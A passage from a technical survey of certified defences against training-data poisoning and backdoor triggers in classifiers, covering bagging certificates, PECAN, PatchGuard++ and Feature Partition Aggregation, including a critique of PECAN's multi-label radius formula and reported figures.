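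For such inputs, retraining doesn't allow a larger failure probability per input if all the certificates must hold together. Suppose the defender trains a new ensemble after every 10,000 inputs and uses the full α = 0.001 for each ensemble. The certificates in each batch then hold together with 99.9% confidence, but over 1,000 batches we should expect up to one batch with a wrong certificate. To cover a trillion inputs together, the defender would have to divide α among 100 million ensembles and then among the 10,000 inputs of each. Every input would again get 10⁻¹⁵, and the unanimous radius would again be 375.

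Whether to retrain therefore depends on how the defender wants to allocate the failure probability. Retraining between batches of predictions can keep their errors separate, so that one unlucky ensemble doesn't affect every future prediction. A defender who only wants larger radii would do better to add models to the existing ensemble.

But the defender can't keep adding models until the certificate looks good. The ordinary bound holds for a number of votes fixed in advance, and checking it repeatedly raises the probability that one of the bounds is too high. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) solves this for evasion certificates by planning s steps and allowing a failure probability of α/s in each. At every step, the procedure draws new samples and then certifies the input, gives up or continues with a much larger sample. If a defender planned for 1,000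 models and, if necessary, a further 10,000, the radius at the first step would fall only from 406 images to 405.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the defender can stop or continue sampling at any point. The usual evasion procedure draws 100,000 samples per input, although ten may be enough to show that certification will fail, and sometimes 100,000 are too few. Stopping early saves less in poisoning defences because all inputs share the same models, and the input with the closest vote may still need a large ensemble. Continuing is still useful because every added model can improve the certificates for all inputs.

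### Inputs chosen after probing the ensemble

The Bonferroni correction assumes that the inputs don't depend on which bags the defender drew. An attacker who can query the deployed ensemble can break this assumption by submitting an input, seeing the prediction, altering the input slightly and trying again. With enough attempts, they may find an input on which these particular 1,000 models agree by chance, although models trained on other random bags would not.

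Voráček and Hein raise this problem when they discuss a 2022 attack on evasion certificates. They couldn't reproduce the attack's results. The attack refined its altered images step by step and checked the smoothed classifier's vote many times. They point out that anyone who tries enough candidates will eventually find an apparent failure through lucky sampling.

One remedy is to cover every possible input, so that it no longer matters how the attacker chooses. MNIST has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, and the correction works for this number too:

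| Inputs covered together | Radius, 1,000 unanimous models | Radius, 10,000 unanimous models |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 406 | 413 |
| A trillion images | 375 | 410 |
| Every black-and-white image | 47 | 353 |
| Every image with 256 grey levels | none | 95 |

With 1,000 models, the radius falls to 47, and more than 32 dissenting votes leave no positive radius at all. With 10,000, the defender keeps most of it. If an input consists of b bits, a unanimous vote can give a certificate that covers all inputs only if

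N > b + log₂(1/α).

The second term is about 10 for α = 0.001, so the minimum is about 794 models for black-and-white MNIST images, 6,282 for images with 256 grey levels and 24,586 for full-colour CIFAR10 images.

The defender does not need to cover every input if the attacker can ask only a limited number of questions and sees only the predicted label. With two labels, the attacker's second input can depend on the first answer, which gives two possible second inputs, four possible third inputs, and so on. A given strategy can therefore reach at most 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 different inputs within 100 questions. Dividing α among all of them leaves a radius of 332 with 1,000 unanimous models.

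The same calculation shows why it helps to keep the vote counts secret. If the ensemble also reports how many of its 1,000 models voted for each label, every answer has 1,001 possible values instead of two. The number of inputs that the attacker can reach then grows so quickly that 100 questions reduce the certified radius to zero. Publishing the certified radius with each prediction also reveals something about the count.

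These are worst-case figures, since the calculation leaves out how hard it would be to find an input with a false certificate. The attacker would also need a way to recognise such an input. Someone who knows the training data could train other models on random bags and look for inputs on which those models disagree with the defender's.

Deterministic certificates don't have this problem. A count over fixed partitions is valid for every input, even one that an attacker found after a billion attempts, because the certificate doesn't treat the trained models as a random sample. This validity under repeated probing is a better argument for deterministic methods than the number of predictions. But neither deterministic nor probabilistic trigger-less certificates cover changes the attacker makes to the input, so probing may still reveal an input that a clean ensemble would also misclassify.

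### An attacker who knows the random seeds

The bagging proof also assumes that the attacker chooses the poison without knowing the bags. If the defender publishes the training code with a fixed random seed, an attacker who knows the number and order of the training examples can run the code before poisoning anything and see which examples will appear in each bag.

On average, 200 poisoned MNIST images appear in 284 of 1,000 random bags of 100. By a rough estimate, an attacker who knows the bags could reach 900 of them with about 200 images by choosing the images that appear in the most bags. In the worst case, all 900 models vote for the attacker's label. The defender then sees a 90% vote and certifies it against 274 changes, even though 200 changes produced it. The stated failure probability doesn't cover this case, because it is an average over bags that the attacker can't predict.

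The defender can avoid this by drawing the seed after collecting the data. If the seed leaks before collection ends, a certificate for fixed bags still holds, but its radius is much smaller. Deep Partition Aggregation does not require the hash function or the training seeds to be secret.

Attackers can also target the random number generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked evasion certificates by tampering with the generator that produces the noise. Their first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, which is fairly easy to notice. The second changed one bit in every 64 inside PCG64, the default generator in Python's NumPy library. It made robustness look up to 81 times larger or smaller than it was, and the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect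 it.

Dahiya and colleagues didn't study poisoning, but bagging depends on the generator in a similar way. If a manipulated generator put certain training examples into far more bags than others, an attacker who controlled those examples would affect more votes than the proof allows for. But the attacker would have to interfere with the defender's software, which poisoning attackers are usually assumed unable to do.

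### The vote that the certificate describes

Even when all these assumptions hold, a probabilistic certificate doesn't describe the trained ensemble. Jia and colleagues define the bagging prediction as the winner of an idealised vote over all possible bags, and the 1,000 trained models only estimate that vote. The certificate is a claim that the idealised vote has the same winner with clean data as with poisoned data.

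Suppose the 1,000 models trained on the suspect data all agree, and the defender certifies their answer against 406 changes. The idealised share on this data is then at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. On the clean data it could be as low as 0.5002, which is still enough for the same label to win the idealised vote. But 1,000 models trained on the clean data could then have produced a majority for the other label almost half the time, and they probably wouldn't have produced a certificate for either label.

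A defender may want to know what another ensemble of 1,000 models would have predicted if trained on clean data. Guaranteeing the same majority with a further failure probability of 0.001 requires an idealised share of about 0.549 on clean data, which reduces the radius from 406 to about 350. The gap between the two radii narrows with more models, because a larger ensemble is less likely to differ from the idealised vote.

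Voráček and Hein make the same distinction when they criticise the 2022 attack. In that attack, an altered image counted as a failure of the certificate if the sampled vote produced a different label. But a narrow majority in the sample may be due to chance, and the idealised vote may not have changed. To show that a certificate is false, the attacker needs a majority large enough to pass its own confidence bound.

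Deterministic certificates apply to the N models that the defender uses, not to an idealised vote. Those models are trained by a repeatable procedure, and the certificates give the answer they would have produced if trained on clean data.

However, the failure probability is often an overestimate. A thousand votes can't produce a bound above 0.993 at α = 0.001, so the bound can't be wrong when the true share is higher, and only inputs with less agreement risk a false certificate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* notes this property of the standard interval.

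### Rounding errors

The failure probability doesn't cover errors in computer arithmetic either. Smoothing proofs assume that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from a slightly different image. But computers round the result of each addition, which can leave traces of the original pixel value in the last digits.

Voráček and Hein show this with a classifier that takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result is exactly x. The check almost always succeeds when x is 210/255 plus noise, but only 46% of the time when x is 0 plus noise. With 100,000 samples, the standard method certifies the answer at 210/255 for a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

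Another test used an artificial classifier for 1,000 CIFAR10 test images, sorted into two classes. The standard method gave it 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, although every image had a neighbour within a distance of 1 that the classifier put in the other class.

Voráček and Hein solve this by drawing noise from a distribution that keeps the noisy pixels on a fixed grid of values, and by calculating its probabilities accurately enough for the proof. This takes essentially no extra time for ordinary images. On normally trained CIFAR10 networks, certified accuracy was within about one percentage point of the standard method's, so they found no sign that real networks exploit the rounding.

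Poisoning certificates that use Gaussian noise, such as RAB and some versions of the Rose and Oprea framework, depend on the same argument. They are stated to hold for any learning algorithm, including an artificial one that reads the last digits. A similar grid should work for training images, whose pixels also have a limited number of values. Plain bagging doesn't need a grid, because it copies training examples without altering them.

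### When the training data changes

Deterministic and probabilistic methods both require retraining when new training data arrives. A certificate applies only to the dataset on which the models were trained, so it doesn't cover examples added later. The number of models the defender has to retrain depends mainly on how much data each one uses.

In Deep Partition Aggregation, a new example requires retraining only the model for its partition. Bagging allows a similar update. If b new examples join the existing n, the defender independently replaces each entry in every bag, with probability b/(n + b), with a randomly chosen new example. The updated bags have the same distribution as bags drawn from the enlarged dataset, and only the models whose bags changed need retraining.

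With about 100 MNIST images per model, the two methods need almost the same amount of retraining. Adding 60 images affects about 9.5% of the models with either method, and adding 600 affects about 63%. Finite Aggregation trains several models on each example, so it must retrain more of them. RAB and the method of Wang and colleagues train every model on the whole dataset, so a single new example requires retraining the entire ensemble.

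When new data arrives, bagging requires two precautions that a deterministic method doesn't. The defender must make the random replacements after the data has arrived, so that the person who supplied it can't predict which bags it will enter. The certificates for the enlarged dataset also need their own share of the failure probability if they are to hold at the same time as the earlier ones.

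## Partitions combined with evasion certificates, 2023

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) doesn't cover triggers, and BagFlip covers them only with probabilistic certificates. In January 2023, Zhang and colleagues, who had earlier called for deterministic certificates, introduced PECAN. It keeps DPA's fixed partitions and adds an evasion certificate for each trained model. This certificate proves that the model gives the same answer for every permitted change to a given input.

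### How PECAN counts votes

PECAN has three steps:

1. As in DPA, the defender trains one model on each of N fixed partitions.
2. Every model predicts a label for the input x. An evasion certifier then tries to prove that the model would predict the same label for every input in π(x), the set of versions that the attacker can make with a permitted trigger.
3. The label with the most votes wins. All models vote, but the defender counts those without a proof as lost when calculating the radius.

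Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number of certified votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of models without a proof, whatever they voted for. The certified radius is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋,

where t accounts for ties as in DPA's formula. A negative value means that there is no certificate. A radius of 0 means that no permitted trigger can change the answer as long as the training data is clean.

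Suppose 100 models classify a program, with 80 certified votes for "malicious", 5 certified votes for "benign" and 15 models without a proof. If ties go to "malicious", the radius is (80 − 5 − 15)/2 = 30 insertions or deletions, or 15 modifications. In the worst case, the trigger moves all 15 uncertified models to "benign", making the count 80 to 20. Thirty insertions or deletions then move 30 more votes and produce a tie at 50.

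To prove the formula for two labels, suppose the attacker makes r insertions or deletions and adds a trigger. The models fall into three groups:

- The N₃ models without a proof may all vote for the runner-up.
- At most r certified models have a changed partition. Their evasion proofs don't apply after retraining, so they may also vote for the runner-up.
- The remaining certified models have the same training data as before, so they are the same models, and their proofs guarantee the same votes.

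The winner therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes and the runner-up gets at most N₂ + r + N₃, so the winner still wins by the definition of r.

Each uncertified vote for the winner lowers the radius by one relative to DPA. An uncertified vote for the runner-up does not change it, because DPA already counts that vote against the winner. In the example, if all 15 uncertified models had voted "malicious", DPA would have certified 45 insertions or deletions, but its certificate would not have covered the trigger.

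### The missing case with three labels

The printed formula can fail when there are more than two labels. Consider 21 models that vote on three labels, with ties going to A:

| Label | Certified votes | Uncertified votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The runner-up is B, because PECAN ranks the labels by total votes. B has no certified votes, so the formula gives (10 − 0 − 6)/2 = 2. But a trigger might move all six uncertified models from B to C, and C would then win by 11 votes to 10. The attacker wouldn't need to poison anything, so even a radius of 0 would be wrong.

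The proof in Appendix A of the PECAN paper doesn't cover this case. After bounding the votes for the winner and the runner-up, Zhang and colleagues assert that no other label can get more votes than the runner-up's upper bound. This is true only if no other label has more certified votes than the runner-up, which they don't justify. *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (Zhang, 2024), the doctoral thesis of PECAN's first author, repeats both the formula and this step.

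The repair is simple. Let C(y) be the number of certified votes for label y. The defender calculates

⌊(N₁ − C(y) − N₃ − t(y))/2⌋

for every label y other than the winner, where t(y) is 1 if a tie would go to y, and takes the smallest result. Apart from ties, this amounts to replacing N₂ with the largest certified count among all the other labels. The proof for two labels then works for each rival separately. In the example, C has five certified votes, so the numerator is 10 − 5 − 6 = −1 and there is no certificate.

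The two formulas agree when there are only two labels or when every model has a proof. Otherwise, the printed radius can be too large by about half the number of uncertified votes for the runner-up. The malware results don't change, since EMBER has two labels. The certified accuracies on the ten-class MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets could be too high if the code follows the printed formula. The size of the error would depend on how often a third label has more certified votes than the runner-up, which the paper doesn't report.

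### CROWN-IBP as the evasion certifier

For small triggers, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that calculates limits on a neural network's output. As a simple example, suppose a one-layer detector adds up weighted features and classifies a program as malicious if the sum is positive. For one program the sum is 3.0, and the attacker may change three features. If the three most damaging changes lower the sum by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, it can't fall below 0.4, so the detector will still classify the program as malicious.

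In a deeper network, the same calculation gives a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the first layer, and the certifier passes these intervals through the later layers. The intervals become too wide because the calculation allows different units to reach their limits at once, even though they may need different triggers to do so. CROWN-IBP recovers some of the lost precision by bounding each unit with straight lines and tracing the output back to the input.

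CROWN-IBP is an incomplete certifier, so it may fail to prove that a model is safe even when it is. A complete certifier finds either a proof or an input that changes the model's answer, but takes longer. PECAN can use either kind of certifier.

Ordinary networks rarely allow tight limits, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the base models with CROWN-IBP. This training starts with the usual objective and gradually shifts to making the worst-case output correct. With 600 MNIST partitions, each model trained for 300 passes over its data, with 3 on the usual objective, 180 on a changing mixture of the two, and 117 on the worst-case objective alone.

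### Comparison with BagFlip

In the comparison with BagFlip, the trigger could change one feature of the test input. BagFlip allowed the attacker to change only one feature of each poisoned training example, while PECAN let the attacker rewrite, insert or delete whole examples. The number of partitions sets an upper limit on PECAN's radius, which it reaches only if all the models agree and all have proofs:

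| Dataset | Partitions | Examples per model | Most modified examples PECAN can cover | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 100 | 150 (0.25%) | 5.0 hours |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 300 (0.5%) | 5.9 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 750 (1.25%) | 10.5 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 12 (0.024%) | 0.6 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 500 | 25 (0.05%) | 0.6 hours |
| EMBER | 200 | 3,000 | 50 (0.008%) | 1.3 hours |
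| EMBER | 400 | 1,500 | 100 (0.017%) | 0.6 hours |

The training times are for one graphics processor. The 400 EMBER models took less time to train than the 200 because Zhang and colleagues trained them for half as many passes over their data.

On CIFAR10 and EMBER, PECAN had a higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every amount of poisoning, with similar ordinary accuracy. With BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues could replace a feature with 20% probability on MNIST but only 5% on CIFAR10 and EMBER, which is too little noise for useful certificates. PECAN's radii were also small, which they list as a limitation. No certificate in the comparison covers an attacker who can modify 101 of the 600,000 EMBER programs.

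How PECAN compares with BagFlip on MNIST depends on the network BagFlip uses. Zhang and colleagues first gave BagFlip the same kind of fully connected network as PECAN, and PECAN with 3,000 partitions had a higher certified accuracy at every amount of poisoning. The original BagFlip experiments used convolutional networks, which suit images better. Against BagFlip with those networks, PECAN had a higher certified accuracy only up to a poisoning level of 0.63% of the training set, or 378 images. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip could still certify some predictions, while PECAN certified none.

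Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to PECAN counting each modification as two changes. But BagFlip's larger certificates cover only one changed pixel per training image, so neither method's guarantee includes the other's.

CROWN-IBP also handles triggers that slightly change every pixel. Zhang and colleagues tested changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR10, and found certified accuracies similar to those for a one-feature trigger.

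### Malware with a trigger

Zhang and colleagues ran the XBA attack on EMBER with signatures that changed one, two or three features, poisoning 600 training programs each time. DPA and PECAN used 3,000 partitions, and CROWN-IBP on its own used one model trained on all the data. The table gives the percentages of wrong answers, correct answers and refusals to answer, in that order:

| Defence | One-feature trigger | Two features | Three features | Clean test set, three-feature attack |
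|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75 / 84.25 / 0 | 44.26 / 55.74 / 0 | 67.16 / 32.84 / 0 | 1.63 / 98.37 / 0 |
| DPA | 25.15 / 43.39 / 31.46 | 33.87 / 23.61 / 42.52 | 33.91 / 41.89 / 24.20 | 15.74 / 79.06 / 5.20 |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.01 / 48.27 / 34.72 | 8.81 / 40.35 / 50.84 | 6.64 / 28.87 / 64.49 | 5.69 / 62.04 / 32.27 |
| PECAN | 3.82 / 49.44 / 46.74 | 3.38 / 35.27 / 61.34 | 2.19 / 29.46 / 68.35 | 1.14 / 42.44 / 56.42 |

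Zhang and colleagues call the wrong answers "attack success", which they define as the share of inputs that the defence classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. The reported figures can't follow this definition. The three percentages add up to 100, apart from rounding, which leaves no share for inputs that the defence gets wrong even without a trigger. The paper also reports "attack success" on the clean test set, which has no trigger. The figures therefore seem to include all the defence's wrong answers.

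If CROWN-IBP's proofs are correct, PECAN's true rate under the definition must be zero, because PECAN would have given its certified wrong answers even without the trigger.

The DPA figures show how a trigger can succeed despite a certificate that covers only training data. To cover 600 modifications, DPA needs a radius of 1,200 insertions or deletions, and therefore at least 2,700 of the 3,000 votes. At most 600 models had a poisoned program in their partition. So for each of the 33.91% of programs that DPA wrongly certified as benign, at least 2,100 models trained without any poisoned data voted "benign". Either the changed features caused these models to misclassify the program, or they would have misclassified it anyway.

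CROWN-IBP has the opposite weakness. It proves that the trigger doesn't change the trained model's prediction, but that prediction may already be wrong because the model was trained on poisoned data.

Much of the difference between the methods comes from refusals. With the three-feature trigger, 45% of DPA's answers were wrong, compared with 19% for CROWN-IBP and 7% for PECAN. But PECAN answered on only about a third of the malware. On clean test programs, it refused more than half the time, while the undefended detector classified 98.37% correctly. PECAN needs 2,700 of 3,000 votes to answer, each with a proof, so even moderate disagreement causes a refusal.

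Zhang and colleagues also had PECAN output a prediction for every input, with or without a certificate. It then misclassified 25.47% of the malware with the three-feature trigger. Isolation Forest, the best of the filters and training methods without guarantees, misclassified 28.74%. This isn't clear evidence that PECAN is better, since the standard error for Isolation Forest was 8.71 percentage points and PECAN ran only once. Isolation Forest was more accurate on clean data, at 94.16% compared with PECAN's 89.15%.

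### Image patches and PatchGuard++

For larger triggers, Zhang and colleagues replaced CROWN-IBP with PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal (2021) designed to detect a square patch placed anywhere in a test image. PatchGuard++ uses a convolutional network in which each internal feature depends on a small region of the image, so a patch can affect only a limited block of features. The defender moves a mask across the features and makes a prediction at each position. One of these positions hides every feature the patch has affected.

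PatchGuard++ raises an alert if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has confidence above a threshold τ. It certifies a clean image if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ. Any patched version of that image then produces either the correct answer or an alert.

This is weaker than PECAN requires. PECAN's proof assumes that a certified model keeps its vote when the attacker adds or removes a trigger, but with PatchGuard++ the vote can turn into an alert. If all 80 certified models in the earlier example raised alerts, the winner would have no certified votes left.

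The settings in PECAN's experiments widen the gap. A higher τ makes alerts rarer, and at τ = 1 PatchGuard++ never raises one. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 on MNIST and 0.99 on the CIFAR10 aeroplane/bird pair, and state that PECAN with τ = 1 is equivalent to DPA. That equivalence implies that they treated a model as certified whenever PatchGuard++ raised no alert. Under Xiang and Mittal's certificate, practically no model would be certified at τ = 1. The MNIST results therefore have no certificate against the trigger, and the CIFAR10 results rely on the absence of an alert, which does not prove that a prediction is safe from the trigger.

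They are still useful as measurements of one attack. Using BadNets, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of each training set without changing the labels. The trigger was an 8 × 8 patch on the CIFAR10 pair, and one of nine different 4 × 4 patches on MNIST. PECAN used 100 partitions on the CIFAR10 pair and 600 on MNIST. Friendly Noise, a training method without guarantees, is included for comparison:

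| Dataset and defence | Wrong, with trigger | Correct, with trigger | No answer, with trigger | Correct, clean test set | No answer, clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 pair, none | 95.54% | 4.46% | 0% | 89.74% | 0% |
| Friendly Noise | 16.74% | 83.26% | 0% | 86.02% | 0% |
| PatchGuard++ | 1.64% | 0.30% | 98.07% | 77.18% | 18.33% |
| DPA | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 70.00% | 23.45% |
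| PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 69.60% | 23.95% |
| MNIST, none | 84.93% | 15.07% | 0% | 92.61% | 0% |
| Friendly Noise | 11.41% | 88.59% | 0% | 85.33% | 0% |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.76% | 4.77% | 94.47% | 38.71% | 60.84% |
| DPA and PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 74.92% | 20.31% |

The percentages for PECAN on triggered CIFAR10 images add up to 101, so at least one of them must contain an error.

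On the CIFAR10 pair, the alerts reduced wrong answers from 6.21% with DPA to 0.87%, while correct answers fell by fewer than two points. Friendly Noise classified far more of the patched images correctly, but it gave many more wrong answers and had no guarantee. A defender who can pass uncertain images to a human might prefer PECAN.

Zhang and colleagues chose τ to maximise the number of correct answers minus wrong answers under the attack, which a defender without examples of the attack couldn't do. On MNIST, the chosen τ turns off the alerts, so PECAN is the same method as DPA. They suggest that the attack was too weak for the patch to fool models trained on clean data, which would explain why turning off the alerts gave the best result.

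A certifier that guarantees the correct answer would meet the requirements of PECAN's proof, but it is harder to build. In Xiang and Mittal's comparison on CIFAR10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, BagCert guaranteed the correct answer for 60.0% of the test images, while PatchGuard++ with τ = 0.5 guaranteed either the correct answer or an alert for 76.3%.

### The cost of each prediction

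Like DPA, PECAN does not need retraining to make new predictions. Once the defender has counted the certified votes, calculating the radius takes a few arithmetic operations. In the MNIST comparison, BagFlip took 8 hours to prepare its lookup table.

PECAN has to run the evasion certifier on every model for each new input. With BagFlip, most of the certification computation happens before the first prediction, when the lookup table is built. With CROWN-IBP and small networks, PECAN's certificates took seconds. Stronger verifiers for larger networks can take much longer. Zhang and colleagues used one called αβ-CROWN on 100 ResNets, a common type of deep image network, and needed 42 minutes to certify a single TinyImageNet image, or about 25 seconds per model. At this rate, certifying 10,000 images one after another would take more than nine months.

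They conclude that this combination isn't practical yet and suggest having the models share intermediate results, since they all process the same input. PatchGuard++ is faster and works with a network about as large as a ResNet-50, but doesn't provide the proof that PECAN needs.

### In what sense PECAN is model-agnostic

PECAN's voting rule is model-agnostic because it uses only each model's label and whether the certifier found a proof. The ensemble could therefore contain neural networks, decision trees or both. But finding a proof usually requires knowledge of how the model works, so Zhang and colleagues describe PECAN as suitable for any model that supports deterministic evasion certification. They describe BagFlip as model-agnostic without this condition.

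*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) distinguishes black-box certificates from white-box ones, which use a model's internal structure. PECAN combines the two. It treats training as a black box by assuming that one poisoned example can control a model, then uses the trained model's internal structure to analyze the trigger.

A black-box evasion certificate is possible if the set of permitted triggers is small enough to check completely. A black-and-white MNIST image has only 785 versions that differ from it in at most one pixel, including the original. The defender could run every model on all of them, which takes about 2.4 million predictions for an ensemble of 3,000. With this check, PECAN would be deterministic, fully model-agnostic and valid against both poisoning and one-pixel triggers.

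The approach soon becomes impractical. If each EMBER feature has two values, a program has about 2.2 billion versions with at most three features changed. An 8 × 8 black-and-white patch in a known position has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. Checking only some versions isn't enough, because a model we know nothing about could change its prediction on one we skipped. To cover larger triggers without inspecting the models' internals, a defender has to restrict which features each model receives, as Feature Partition Aggregation does, or accept a probabilistic certificate.

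### After PECAN

Zhang and colleagues suggest improving PECAN with Finite Aggregation or a run-off election, either of which would require small changes to the calculation. In Finite Aggregation, poisoning a model that the defender has already counted as lost does no further damage, so the calculation would count only certified models when measuring the damage from each part of the data. In a run-off, the certifier would have to prove that the trigger can't change which of the two finalists a model ranks higher.

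Later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the training process itself and states that partition defences can't handle backdoors. That is true of DPA and its extensions, but PECAN shows that a partition defence can handle backdoors if it includes an evasion certificate. Rose and Oprea's October 2026 review of deterministic partition defences lists DPA, its extensions and Feature Partition Aggregation, but not PECAN.

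*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) is the closest to a successor. Its EnsembleCert method also uses information from inside the base models, but to protect against changed training labels instead of triggers. DPA counts a model's vote as lost after a single changed label. EnsembleCert instead takes into account the base models' resistance to label changes, which gives considerably larger certificates. With robust base models, an ensemble with few partitions could outperform one with many, which would help on datasets such as CIFAR10, where models trained on small partitions perform poorly.

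Adding EnsembleCert's analysis to PECAN would require a broader evasion proof than PECAN's, which applies only to the model the defender has trained. Changing even one label produces a different model. To keep counting that model's vote, the defender would need a proof that covers every model the changed labels could produce and every permitted trigger.

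## Splitting the input as well as the data, 2023 to 2026

PECAN needs an evasion certifier because each of its models sees the whole input, so a trigger reaches all of them. A defender can avoid needing one by giving each model a separate subset of the features. A trigger that changes three features then reaches at most three models, and the defender can count those votes as lost without knowing how the models work.

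### Feature Partition Aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which they describe as the transpose of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). If the training set is a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature, DPA gives each model some of the rows and FPA gives each model some of the columns:

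1. A fixed rule divides the features into T groups.
2. The defender trains one model per group, using only the features in that group but all the training examples and their labels.
3. To classify an input, each model receives the features in its own group and votes. The label with the most votes wins.

The certified radius is half the winner's lead, as in DPA, but it is measured in features. Each feature belongs to one group, so changing it can switch only one vote. Suppose the 2,351 EMBER features are split into 21 groups of about 112, and 15 models classify a program as malicious and 6 as benign. The radius is ⌊(15 − 6)/2⌋ = 4. An attacker can change any four features, in every training program and in the program being classified, without changing the answer.

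Let F be the set of features the attacker changes anywhere in the training data and G the set the attacker changes in the test input. The guarantee holds as long as the union F ∪ G has at most r members, so a feature changed in both places counts only once. For the three-feature signature in the XBA malware attack, the union has three members whether 600 programs carry the signature or all 600,000 do. The same radius r covers attacks on the training data alone or the test input alone.

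Hammoudeh and Lowd considered data whose features come from different suppliers, such as a network in which each sensor measures one feature. Someone who controls one sensor can alter that feature in every example, so no method that counts poisoned examples can certify anything.

The proof holds only if nothing mixes the features before the split. For example, if the software first rescaled each image by its average brightness, one altered pixel would change the input to every model.

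### Accuracy and speed

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with randomized ablation, a probabilistic evasion defence that classifies up to 100,000 copies of an input, each with all but a few randomly chosen features hidden. Besides two image datasets, they used Weather, where the task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and Ames, where it is to predict a house price to within 15%. The median radius is the number of changed features at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%:

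| Dataset | Features | Median radius, FPA | Median radius, ablation | Accuracy, FPA | Accuracy, ablation | Time per certificate, FPA | Time per certificate, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1,024 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 0.0073 s | 5.4 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 0.0029 s | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 0.0001 s | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 0.00035 s | 0.38 s |

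With fewer models, FPA matched ablation's median radius of 10 on the image datasets and was more accurate, at 75.0% on CIFAR10 and 96.1% on MNIST. Ablation's certificates don't cover poisoned training data.

The image results use a run-off election. With an ordinary vote, the median radius is 11 on CIFAR10 and 9 on MNIST. The results also depend on how the pixels are divided among the models. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels at regular intervals across the whole image. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups.

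FPA certifies a prediction quickly because it runs each model only once, and the experiments in the table used between 21 and 115 models. On CIFAR10 with 115 models and MNIST with 60, training on one computer took about ten times as long as for ablation, which needs only one model. On Weather and Ames, FPA trained faster than ablation because it could use decision trees. FPA works with any kind of model, while ablation generally needs one that can learn from inputs with hidden features, such as a neural network.

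As with other deterministic methods, new predictions require no retraining. Adding training data requires more retraining than in DPA. Every model uses every example, so a single new example means retraining all T models.

### What one change means in FPA

With 180 models on CIFAR10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified about 41% of the test images against changes to any 25 pixel positions. They point out that this covers 1.25 million altered pixels in the 50,000 training images. The positions must be the same in every image, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters one pixel in each of 26 images, choosing a different position each time.

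Changed labels are also a problem, because all the models share the same labels and one wrong label can affect every vote. The main certificate therefore assumes correct labels, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cover label changes in a separate theoretical extension. Inserting or deleting an example also changes every model's training data. If an attacker plants files for a collector to find, FPA can guarantee that a signature in those files made no difference, but not that the files themselves made no difference.

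Splitting the features also loses information. If two features are informative only in combination and end up in different groups, no model can learn from the combination. Hammoudeh and Lowd also allow groups to overlap, but this makes the exact radius computationally hard to find in general, and the results were often worse than with well-chosen separate groups.

### FPA against PECAN

Zhang and colleagues included FPA in their PECAN experiments. On EMBER, with the three-feature signature, it did better than PECAN in every respect:

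| Outcome | FPA | PECAN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with trigger, wrong answer | 0.72% | 2.19% |
| Malware with trigger, correct answer | 34.28% | 29.46% |
| Malware with trigger, no answer | 65.00% | 68.35% |
| Clean test set, correct answer | 76.41% | 42.44% |
| Clean test set, no answer | 23.38% | 56.42% |

The difference on clean programs is large because PECAN has to allow for 600 modified programs, which takes certified votes from 2,700 of its 3,000 models. FPA has to allow for only three modified features, so a lead of seven votes is always enough.

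FPA abstained on every BadNets image, with or without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues split the pixels of each CIFAR10 aeroplane/bird image among 256 models and those of each MNIST image among 56, so each model received only 4 or 14 pixels, respectively. They conclude that the models were guessing.

This may not fully explain the MNIST result, since the 60 models that Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on about 13 pixels each were 87.2% accurate as an ensemble. The size of the attack is also a problem, because it used nine patches of 16 pixels in various locations. Two patches that don't overlap alter 32 pixels, but 56 models can certify at most 28. On the CIFAR10 pair, the patch covers 64 pixels, so at least 192 of the 256 models would have to agree.

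### Splitting sentences by word

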